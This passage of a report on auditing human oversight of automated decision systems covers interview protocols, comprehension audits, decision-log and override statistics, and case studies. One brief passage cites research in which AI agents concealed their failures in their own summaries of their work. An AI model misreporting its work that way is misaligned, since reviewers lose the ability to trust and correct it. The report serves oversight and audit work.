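An auditor can check the answer to "When did you last reject an output, and what happened next?" by looking up the case, date and consequence that the person gives. "Do you feel able to disagree with the system?" is a poor question because it is easy to say yes and hard to check the answer.

Interviewers also learn something when a person can't think of an example. Two of the judges Pruss interviewed said they regularly consulted the risk tool, but neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision. Her guide has the interviewer ask for a case from the past week, a case in which the tool changed the sentence, and a case in which it made no difference. Asking about both outcomes avoids hinting at which one the interviewer hopes to hear.

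Interviewers can ask about events they have observed. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) drew on observation of an agency's meetings, followed by interviews with 20 people there, from programme directors to caseworkers and therapists. The interviewers could then ask someone to expand on a moment from a meeting, such as a complaint about the misuse of a tool.

Near misses are particularly useful. In *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, an interviewee described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary described something completely different, which the social worker discovered only because she read it. The interviewee thought the person being assessed might otherwise have got the wrong care plan. Because this account is second-hand, an auditor would interview the social worker and ask to see both documents. The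 auditor would also ask how often she has time to read a summary that closely and whether anyone acted on her discovery.

A short protocol might look like this:

| Power | Ask an overseer | Ask an affected person | Ask a manager or engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Choose a case from this week. Why did the system give that output? When did you last see it make a mistake, and how could you tell? | What reason did you get? Which parts of it could you check? What would have changed the result? | Which cases does the system handle worst? When did you last tell the overseers about one? |
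| Refusal | Describe the last output you rejected. Whom did you have to ask, how long did it take, and what did anyone say afterwards? Now describe one that you doubted but accepted. | Did you ask for a person to handle your case? What happened to it while you waited? | When did you last speak to someone about how often they override? Who last stopped the system, and why? |
| Revision | What was the last fault you reported? Who replied, and what changed? | Did you challenge the decision? Who looked at it again, and what did the challenge cost you? | Show me the last change that began with a complaint. Which request did you last turn down? |

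The overseer's doubted-but-accepted case is the one most likely to expose pressure, because it leaves no override in the records.

The last column is for examples, because a mechanism may exist only on paper. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 of the AI Act into a list of questions, including whether a feedback mechanism exists to bring overseers' evaluations into system updates. A provider that rarely checks its feedback inbox could answer yes, but it would have more trouble identifying the last update that began with an overseer's message.

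### Child-welfare workers, judges and software developers

Two older studies of tools that give a score or label show what interviews can uncover, though the tools and offices studied may have changed since.

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that decides which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. An algorithm gives each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later enter foster care. A score of 18 or higher leads to an investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagrees has to go through an override process.

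Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked, although it had been in use for about five years. Administrators had deliberately told them little because they feared workers would manipulate the inputs to get the scores they wanted. The workers taught themselves by betting on scores before they appeared and by running the same report with and without a particular relative to see what changed. They identified many of the tool's factors correctly, but some mistakes persisted. For example, they thought that listing more people in a report raised its score, but additional children lowered the model's estimate of risk.

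The screeners could override the tool, but several felt that they shouldn't do so too often. An analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings. Nobody knew of a fixed limit, yet some believed they had crossed an unspoken one in certain months, and some said they had accepted scores against their own judgment. The statistical research showed that these screeners overrode many of the algorithm's errors, but it could not have identified the decisions in which someone privately disagreed with a score and went along with it.

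The workers had even less power to get the tool changed. They could comment on the score in the override form, but rarely got a useful answer. Replies tended to explain why the score was right, and some workers stopped commenting. An agency audit would therefore have found weak understanding, refusal under pressure and almost no revision, even though the office had published a good deal about its algorithm for the public.

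Pruss interviewed 15 judges, three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission about Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument. The state introduced the tool in 2020 to help judges identify people who might suit an alternative sentence. After years of public criticism, officials had cut what judges would see to the words "Additional Information" for defendants at low or high risk and "NA" for the rest. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to seek more information, usually by ordering a background report.

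Nearly all the judges ignored the tool, and all but two had some misconception about it. Some thought it showed them a risk score, or that they had to do something to generate the assessment. One judge didn't believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervisor during the interview with Pruss.

Pruss argues that general distrust of algorithms doesn't explain this. Some of the judges supported other risk tools, and many wanted more data. This tool advised them on ordering background reports, where they already had settled habits, and officials had explained it badly. The judges were completely free to refuse the tool, but an auditor who recorded only that would have missed that most of them did not understand it.

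In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers who used AI agents for programming. The developers put a lot of work into instructions and plans beforehand but rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the results, they often relied on shortcuts, assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimming the agent's summary. With unfamiliar material they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said, adding that every line had "looked legit".

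Another developer, however, read and approved every line, because colleagues would need to know exactly how the code behaved. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than people can read. Whether or not they are right, an auditor can ask when an agent last departed from its plan, who wrote the tests, and what mistake the tests last missed. These developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and people who delegate longer ones may have to rely on shortcuts more.

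### Why people's own accounts mislead

Someone who thinks her manager will see her answers is likely to describe the official procedure. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping interviews confidential and by comparing the answers of current and former staff. If only former staff describe pressure, either current staff are afraid to mention it or conditions have improved. Override records from both periods can help the auditor tell which. Auditors can also ask what colleagues do. In Allegheny County, even workers who did not feel pressed to agree with the tool mentioned that pressure when explaining other people's decisions. Such answers are hearsay, so the auditor should treat them as leads rather than findings.

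Interviewees may also try to please the interviewer. Pruss discloses in her paper that she had campaigned against this kind of technology, and a judge who knew this might have exaggerated how useless the tool was. But the sentencing commission, which had built the tool, found in its own analysis that judges had not changed how often they ordered background reports. Independent figures like these are the best protection, but neutral questions also help. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers to explain what oversight meant to them, rather than giving them a definition to live up to.

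A sincere account can also be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and supply a plausible reason afterwards. In one of their experiments, passers-by picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The pair on the far right was by far the most popular. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

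A caseworker who says she accepted a score because the file supported it may believe this, even if she would have accepted almost any score. The auditor should first ask which pages she opened, in what order, and when she first saw the score, and then ask why she accepted it. She will remember more if the interview takes place on the day of the decision, and the auditor can compare her answers with the software's log. She could also think aloud while she decides, which leaves her less time to construct a reason.

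Finally, people overestimate how well they have checked something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers missed it in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Halfway through, the researchers showed the programmers how their first solutions had done, but this barely lowered their confidence in their later solutions.

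Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, though only for comparing one person's tasks. Sixteen programmers caught one hidden mistake and missed another, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught the mistake. Programmers who generally gave themselves higher ratings were not reliably more thorough than the others. An auditor will therefore learn more by asking "Which of these two cases did you check more carefully?" than by asking "How carefully do you check?"

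Before that experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. Several had noticed only when something went wrong, in one case when the AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviews can't reveal lapses that the interviewees never noticed.

### The comprehension audit

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes an oral examination for research staff at the leading AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Anthropic has also reported that, as of August 2026, its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it did most of a task while a person supervised and approved the output. A person can supervise and approve work without understanding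 it, so the proposal would require staff to explain such work to independent auditors. If they failed, the work could not be released.

The auditors examine one "contribution" at a time. A contribution is a meaningful piece of work that somebody is accountable for, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained, regardless of how much of it AI did. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as fewer comments from human code reviewers. They first read the code, plans and results without telling the team. They may then decide that a contribution they picked for its risk doesn't need a meeting, and explain why in a short report, but they can't drop one they chose at random.

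The team then gets notice of a meeting, but too little for its members to learn what they don't already know. Bodkin and colleagues suggest at most about ninety minutes' notice. Staff may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers, and they must disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. The auditors ask open questions, repeat the answers back to check that they have understood them, and follow up. If the meeting doesn't take place by the deadline, the contribution is restricted as if it had failed until the meeting is held.

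How much the staff need to know depends on the subject:

| Required depth | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design; how the software behaves; how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings; analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings; root causes of its behaviour |

The last row is included because nobody can yet fully explain why large AI models behave as they do, so everyone would fail an examination that required it. The standard also applies to the group as a whole, so at least one person in the room has to be able to answer for each important aspect.

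The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for filling the gaps, or a failure. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The company then has to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Staff or their managers can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that staff don't use the appeal as extra time to study.

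Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented cases. In one, a team has built software that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring model on to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says the software would exclude any run that stopped early. The auditor asks to see where it does this. A colleague opens the code and finds that the software fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails. A fixed questionnaire would probably have missed the problem, because the lead's first answers were good.

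In the other case, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and reports only the second run. The engineer can list the possible causes but can't justify leaving out the first result. The engineer passes with recommendations, because the audit grades understanding, not scientific judgment. The distinction is sensible, since staff who expect to fail for every mistake will hide them. But it may be hard to apply, because the grading rules also require people to be able to reason about weaknesses in their analysis, and another auditor might decide that this engineer couldn't.

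All of this is a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues named the lack of real-world experience as a limitation when they published it in October 2026. They also described a pilot that they would like an AI company to host, in which two auditors would carry out 22 audits over about three months, with no binding consequences. One aim would be for auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90% of the time. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (roughly 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the company's, excluding the time to train the auditors and arrange access. If the auditors found few gaps, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the examination was too easy.

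The threat of a halted release gives a company a reason to care whether its staff understand their work, but it also puts pressure on the people being interviewed. Bodkin and colleagues would prohibit disciplinary action and any effect on performance reviews, but this would not stop coworkers from resenting the person whose answer delayed a launch. The collective standard offers some protection, since no individual has to know everything.

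That standard would not work for most overseers. Members of a research team can share their knowledge, but a caseworker who approves benefit claims alone can't rely on what a colleague knows. The auditor would have to examine caseworkers individually, perhaps by choosing three of each person's recent cases and asking what most affected the score, what relevant information the system could not have had, and what would have made the caseworker reject the score. This would test only understanding, and a caseworker who answered perfectly could still be afraid to override the system.

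### How many people or projects to examine

Bodkin and colleagues give a table of how many audits it takes to find at least one failure. The numbers follow from a short calculation. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail if audited. One contribution picked at random then passes with probability 1 − f. If the picks are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance p of finding at least one failure is

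p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Rearranging gives (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − p, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

rounded up to a whole number. With f = 25% and p = 99%, this is −4.605 / −0.2877, or 16.01. Sixteen audits fall just short, so it takes 17.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
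| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of audits needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. If 1% of contributions would fail, it takes 459 random audits to have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to select contributions by warning signs as well as at random, but this calculation applies only to the random selections.

If 5% of contributions would fail, an auditor who examines 17 still has a 42% chance of finding no failures. Seventeen passes are good evidence that the failure rate is below 25%, but not that it is close to zero.

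The formula also assumes that the examination catches every failure. If it catches only half, the auditor should halve the failure rate in the formula, which raises the number of audits needed from 17 to 35. The picks are not always independent either. Five contributions from the same team may share the same gap, so the auditor learns less from auditing all five than from auditing contributions from five different teams.

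The formula overestimates the number of examinations needed in a small office, because the auditor won't examine the same person twice. If 10 of an office's 40 caseworkers would fail, examining 13 different caseworkers chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 10.

### Teach-back, prediction tests and licensing examinations

Doctors and nurses use a simpler examination called teach-back. After explaining a treatment, the clinician asks the patient to say in their own words what they will do. If the patient gets it wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again. The clinician is checking how clear the explanation was, so a wrong answer doesn't count against the patient.

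This makes teach-back suitable for affected people, who have no duty to study the system used to judge them. An auditor could give ten claimants the letter that refused their benefit and ask each of them why the office refused, what evidence would change the decision and how long they have to appeal. If eight can't answer, the office needs to rewrite the letter. Some people will repeat the letter's phrases without understanding them, so the auditor should also ask about a case with a different fact: "Suppose you had worked ten hours a week instead of twenty. Would you have qualified?"

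To test overseers, the auditor can formalize the Allegheny County screeners' guessing game by giving each overseer 20 past cases with the system's output hidden, asking them to predict each output, and comparing the predictions with the real outputs. The auditor also needs a baseline, because if the system approves 90% of claims, an overseer who always predicts "approve" will be right 90% of the time without understanding anything. The set should therefore contain about as many refusals as approvals.

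Pairs of nearly identical cases are better for finding particular misconceptions. The auditor changes one detail, asks the person whether the score will go up or down, then runs both versions. A pair of reports that differed only in the number of children would have exposed the Allegheny County screeners' mistaken belief about family size.

Someone can predict a system's output without knowing whether it is right, so the auditor should ask after each prediction whether the overseer would accept the output. A bad prediction may also be due to a fault in the system. One Allegheny County supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 when she reran it with no apparent change to the inputs, and training would not have helped her predict that. An overseer can't be expected to predict the exact words of a system that writes text, but can still predict which of 20 documents it will summarise badly.

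Some industries examine people before they start work. In the United States, reactor operators must pass a written examination and an operating test to get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The operating test, which they repeat every year, includes a session in a simulated control room. The simulator tests whether they can act on what they know while alarms are sounding, which an oral examination in a meeting room can't do.

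Bodkin and colleagues cite these examinations as a precedent but note that engineers understand the principles behind a reactor well, whereas much of an AI model's behaviour emerges from training and nobody can work it out from the code. An examiner can still ask an overseer about the system's known failures, its permitted uses and how to stop it. The answers go out of date when the system changes. A caseworker who learned where last year's model tended to fail may look for mistakes in the wrong places after an update. An office that licenses its overseers would therefore need to re-examine them whenever the provider changes the model, and its contract would need to require the provider to announce each change.

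## Decision logs and override statistics

An oral examination can show that a caseworker knows how to recognise a bad score, but she may still be too busy to look for one in her everyday work. Decision logs record that work, because software keeps them as people go through their cases. They include cases that nobody would remember in an interview, and an auditor can analyse thousands of cases at once. But the logs are easy to misread, because they consist mostly of clicks and times, from which the auditor has to infer whether anyone used their judgment.

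### What a usable log contains

A log that holds only final decisions is of little use to an agency audit. The auditor needs seven things for each case:

| Field | What to record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | The exact score, label or text on the reviewer's screen | Whether the decision departed from it |
| Time opened | When the reviewer opened the case, saw the output and decided | How long the review took |
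| Evidence viewed | Which documents the reviewer opened, and when | Whether the reviewer looked beyond the output |
| Action | Accepted, changed, escalated or stopped, and what happened next | Whether an override took effect |
| Reason | The reviewer's own words, or a choice from a list | Whether the same fault keeps coming up |
| Reviewer | A code that stands for one person | Whether a few people make most of the overrides |
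| System version | The model, thresholds and settings in use | Whether behaviour changed after an update |

The software should save each output when it appears, because recalculating it later may give a different result. It may also be hard to find out which version produced an old score. Catalonia's prisons use an algorithm called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an official audit of the algorithm, found that its software had no documentation and that any query or change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier.

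The auditor should check what happened after each override. Suppose a prison psychologist lowers a prisoner's risk level, but a prosecutor later quotes the original level to oppose release. The log would show an override, even though it may not have helped the prisoner.

A log also needs an entry for every output, including those nobody opened. If an overseer is allowed to intervene but doesn't have to, most outputs may take effect unseen, and a log that starts when someone opens a case will omit them.

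### Override rate, review time and evidence-opening rate

Auditors can calculate three basic measures from such a log:

- The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of outputs that reviewers decided on.
- Review time is the time between opening a case and deciding it.
- The evidence-opening rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer opened the relevant evidence before deciding.

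The auditor should look at the whole distribution of review times, because the average can be very misleading. If a reviewer decides nine cases in five seconds each and leaves a tenth open for half an hour over lunch, her average is about three minutes, but her median is five seconds.

Before measuring the evidence-opening rate, the auditor has to decide which evidence counts. A caseworker checking someone's income needs to open the payslips, and opening the cover sheet shouldn't count. It also helps to look at this rate together with the override rate. If caseworkers override 8% of scores after opening the payslips and almost none otherwise, the payslips probably affect their decisions, though caseworkers may also open them mainly when they already doubt the score.

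### Why an override rate alone proves little

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and k the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn. Justified overrides then make up e × h of all cases and mistaken ones make up (1 − e) × k, so

override rate = e × h + (1 − e) × k

With e = 5%, h = 60% and k = 1%, the rate is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0395, or 3.95%. Reviewers who override 3.95% of cases at random, without reading any of them, produce the same figure. The results are very different, as the numbers for 10,000 cases show (assuming that overriding a wrong output always leads to the right decision):

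| | Reviewers who read the cases | Reviewers who override at random | No reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 395 | 395 | 0 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 300 | 20 | 0 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 95 | 375 | 0 |
| Wrong final decisions | 295 | 855 | 500 |

The random reviewers leave more wrong decisions than if nobody had reviewed the cases at all.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Reviewers who override 1% of outputs may be catching every mistake of a system that is wrong 1% of the time, or one mistake in twenty from a system that is wrong 20% of the time. An auditor who knows the error rate can use the override rate to put an upper limit on the share of errors the reviewers catch. Since k can't be negative, h can't be more than the override rate divided by e, which in the second case is 1% / 20%, or 5%.

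To estimate e, the auditor can ask experts to recheck the overrides and a random sample of the accepted outputs. In the example above, the experts would find that 300 of the 395 overrides were justified. A sample of 480 of the 9,605 accepted outputs would contain about ten errors, which suggests that reviewers missed about 200 errors and caught 300 out of 500. This estimate is rough because finding ten errors in the sample is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 5 to 18, which means h could be anywhere from about 45% to 76%. Planting known errors among the cases measures h more directly.

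Rechecking works less well for predictions, because the right answer may not be known for years. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested new models for RisCanvi on prisoners released in 2019, which required data on reoffending up to 2024. Even with such data, if a prisoner with a low score reoffends, that doesn't prove staff should have overridden the score, since some low-risk people do reoffend.

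### Polish job centres, Catalan prisons and Cigna's doctors

Clerks in the Polish job centres changed the algorithm's category in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited in *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. Heavy workloads and wary managers discouraged overrides.

In an official evaluation, however, 44% of the local job centres that employed the clerks called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. An auditor who took the override rate as a measure of agreement would have concluded that the algorithm was almost always right.

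The national figure also doesn't show how offices differed. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was final in many areas, while staff elsewhere used it as one part of a broader assessment. Clerks may also have adjusted some decisions to suit the unemployed person. They could do this without an override, because the algorithm used answers that they entered. For instance, clerks had to choose one of 22 options to describe a person's main obstacle to finding work. If a clerk chose a different option to get the person a better category, the log would show an accepted output.

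The public figures for RisCanvi come from one official, Jordi Camps, who headed the prison service's rehabilitation work. He said in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that in "95% of cases, if not more", the algorithm's result matched the one chosen by the staff who validate it. He told El País, in Pascual's *RisCanvi* (2021), that professionals change the result in only 1% of cases. The two statements are compatible, but they leave open whether staff depart from the algorithm in 5% of cases or 1%. Both figures are spoken estimates, so an auditor would ask for the yearly counts behind them, and whether they cover all five risks RisCanvi predicts, which include self-harm and violence in prison as well as reoffending.

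The low figure doesn't show that RisCanvi is rarely wrong. Dribia Data Research found that, of the prisoners who went on to reoffend, the full version of the algorithm had rated 81% as medium or low risk. This is partly because officials set thresholds that limit how many people are wrongly rated high risk. Dribia's audit examined only the algorithm's results, not what staff did with them. Martínez Cristóbal, in a study of legal, technical and institutional documents, concludes that human oversight of RisCanvi and another Spanish risk tool is ineffective in practice. Decision logs could test that conclusion, though the records may be incomplete. Singh and Castillo report that prisoners should be evaluated with RisCanvi every six months, but most have longer gaps in their records.

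Reporters at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal records of PXDX, a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. PXDX flags claims where the test doesn't match the diagnosis on a list of approved combinations. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February. At one minute each, this would have taken about 2,017 hours, more than the 1,416 hours in those two months.

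Former employees said that doctors signed off denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50, so the 1.2-second average is not the time a doctor spent looking at each claim. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient was denied care. ProPublica reports that Cigna declined to answer detailed questions about the numbers.

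These times are much stronger evidence than the Polish and Catalan override rates, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But they don't provide an override rate. According to former Cigna doctors, the spreadsheet counted only denials, so it would not show how often a doctor looked at a flagged claim and decided to pay it.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

An auditor rarely knows which outputs in a log were wrong. A fault in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool gave De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova a chance to find out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

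The tool went live in August 2016 and scores each report from 1 to 20. It estimates the risk that a child will be placed in foster care or be the subject of another report, and it displays the highest score for any child involved. Reports with a foster-care score of 18 or higher carry a "mandatory" flag, and the county investigates them by default.

Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. Most of the resulting scores were right or nearly right, but others were far off, and some reports were flagged by mistake or lacked a flag they should have had. The county later disclosed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They excluded reports without a score and those where screeners had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which the law required the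 county to investigate. This left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

They first checked whether the tool influenced screeners' decisions. Screeners investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, but chose different ones. Among reports whose recalculated scores warranted a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

However, screeners used some judgment of their own. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate a report that should have been flagged whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

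The recalculated score is only the model's estimate of risk, so a decision that agrees with it can still be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at what social workers found when they visited the families. Among investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

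The screeners could do so because they had the details of the call and could look up the family's records directly, where the correct data was still available. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether screeners hired later would do as well. They also point out that the tool didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the wrong inputs, but it might also have persuaded screeners not to check the original records.

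The log doesn't show whether anyone realised a score was wrong. A screener who judged each report mainly on the call and the records would disagree with wrong scores more often, even without noticing they were wrong. The result is also less reassuring for families flagged by mistake, because the county investigated most of them. The result covers only the tool's first 17 months, and screeners who had used the tool for about five years told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt they shouldn't override it too often.

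Auditors can look for similar accidents elsewhere. If an office's fault reports show that its system produced wrong scores for two weeks in March, auditors can compare reviewers' decisions in those weeks with their decisions before and after. This works only if the log saved the scores that reviewers saw, since it may not be possible to recalculate them later. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for example, could not reproduce the faulty calculation for earlier reports.

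### Approving the work of AI agents

People who use AI agents may have to approve dozens of steps in a single task. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this work wears down the attention and skill it requires. They propose looking for three warning signs in the logs:

- Time: reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers spend no longer on complex work than on simple work.
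- Overrides: reviewers disagree with the agent less as time passes or as the work gets more complex.
- Evidence-seeking: reviewers don't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

The last is Mitchell and colleagues' own idea. All three also have innocent explanations. Reviewers may get faster because they have learned where to look, and may override less because the agent has improved. To tell whether reviewers have become less alert, the auditor needs a separate estimate of the agent's error rate before and after the change. If overrides and errors both halved, reviewers may be as alert as ever, but if overrides halved while errors stayed the same, reviewers are probably catching fewer errors.

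The agent's own summary of its work is a poor substitute for a log. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, and recommend checking summaries against the raw record of actions. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. This reduces the agent's influence on reviewers and gives the auditor a record of when they changed their minds to agree with the agent.

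Bodkin and colleagues measured how code review changed in public AI software projects at 224 organisations. They studied pull requests, which are code changes that programmers submit for others to review. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when they detected no AI use, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

In both periods, a human other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use, though the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor. But by June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for code without detected AI use and 36% for code with it. An auditor who looked only at the share of pull requests reviewed would have missed this decline.

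Much of the drop may come from the growing amount of code. Regular contributors' output rose by a median of 183%. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the comment rate would fall to about 35% of what it was. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as before but giving each line less attention.

Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of pull requests. Humans reviewed about half of these accounts' work in early 2024 and less than 30% at the lowest point of the later period. The figure was around 40% among projects active throughout, so part of the decline comes from a change in which projects the data covers.

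Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a guide to where auditors should look. Neither steady nor falling numbers prove whether people still understand the code. The same is true of how often staff intervene in an agent's work, which OpenAI and Anthropic both report. A programmer may intervene because she understands the code and sees a flaw, or only because the program crashed.

### Transcripts of conversations with Claude

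For chatbots, the log is the conversation itself. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. In one pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent its messages word for word, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some later regretted sending them.

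Sharma and colleagues found that the most common kind of severe case, a serious potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They mostly measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what the person did afterwards.

User ratings were a poor warning sign. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. The share of such conversations appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could partly reflect a change in who gave feedback.

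An agency audit covers people's lasting abilities, which this study did not measure. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, for privacy reasons, and they define the harm by what happens to a person in a particular situation. In their example, someone asks an AI to draft a public comment about a forest and submits a text that misstates their view. This person can still write a comment of their own. Someone else might get excellent drafts for two years and lose the ability to write without help, which no single transcript would show. To detect that loss, an auditor would need to follow the same people over time and see what they can do without the AI.

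### How logs mislead

Some of the problems come from what the software counts as review time. A case left open on the screen looks like a long review, so the software should stop the clock after a few minutes without activity. This may still miss time that someone spends reading a long document without touching the mouse. Some systems block approval for the first minute, so the auditor can't tell who spent that minute reading. A cluster of approvals at 61 seconds suggests that many reviewers were waiting for the button to work.

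The reasons recorded for overrides can also be uninformative. If the override form has a list of reasons and most people choose "professional judgment" because it is quick, the auditor doesn't learn why they overrode the system. Free text is better, but busy reviewers may paste the same sentence into every case. The auditor can count identical entries and then compare a sample of them with the case files.

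Logs also leave out work done outside the system. A caseworker may phone a claimant's employer, ask a colleague at the next desk or read a paper file. The log then shows a quick decision with no evidence opened, even though she checked the case thoroughly. Phone records and a few days of observation can show how common this is. The log can also show no evidence opened when a summary page already displays the payslips, because the reviewer doesn't need to open them.

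Logs are usually better evidence that a review was careless than that it was careful. A caseworker who approves 50 cases with one click has not read them individually, but one who opens every document and spends ten minutes on each case may still not have been paying attention.

### Monitoring the reviewers

A log detailed enough for an audit also records someone's working day in detail. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Cigna already tracked its doctors' speed. A follow-up article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' organisation that campaigns for public health insurance, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 with a handling time of four minutes for requests to approve treatment in advance. Doctors complained that they couldn't handle the cases properly in that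 time.

According to Goodhart's law, which Mitchell and colleagues also mention, a measure stops being reliable once people have to meet it as a target, so slower targets would not solve the problem. Staff can meet a 4% minimum override rate by overturning correct outputs, or a requirement to open every file by closing each one unread.

One response is to report figures only for groups. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes this for logs of how employees use AI, with a minimum group size, because scoring individuals would turn the measurements into surveillance and make the data less reliable. Young, a consultant, also proposes thresholds for judging a group's progress. These have not been tested in real workplaces, but the case for group reporting doesn't depend on them.

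An office's override rate can hide differences between reviewers. An office with a rate of 4% may have ten reviewers who each override 4% of cases, or nine who never override and one who overrides 40%. The auditor therefore needs to analyse individual records under code numbers, even if the auditor publishes only the finding that one reviewer made nearly all the overrides. In an office of ten, colleagues will probably guess who that is. Before collecting the data, the auditor should get the employer's written promise not to use it for discipline, as airlines promise before observers enter the cockpit. The auditor should also keep the list that links codes to names away from managers.

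## Process tracing of decisions and of changes

If a claimant asks whether anybody really considered her claim before the office refused it, an auditor can't answer from an override rate, which summarizes thousands of cases. The auditor has to use process tracing, which means reconstructing that decision step by step and testing what caused it. The same method works for changes to a system, including changes that people asked for and never got.

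In psychology, process tracing means recording how someone makes a decision as they make it. In political science, it means testing rival explanations of a single case, such as why a government held back from using nuclear weapons. An auditor can use the psychologists' methods when a caseworker agrees to be observed, and the political scientists' methods after the decision has been made.

### Recording a decision as it happens

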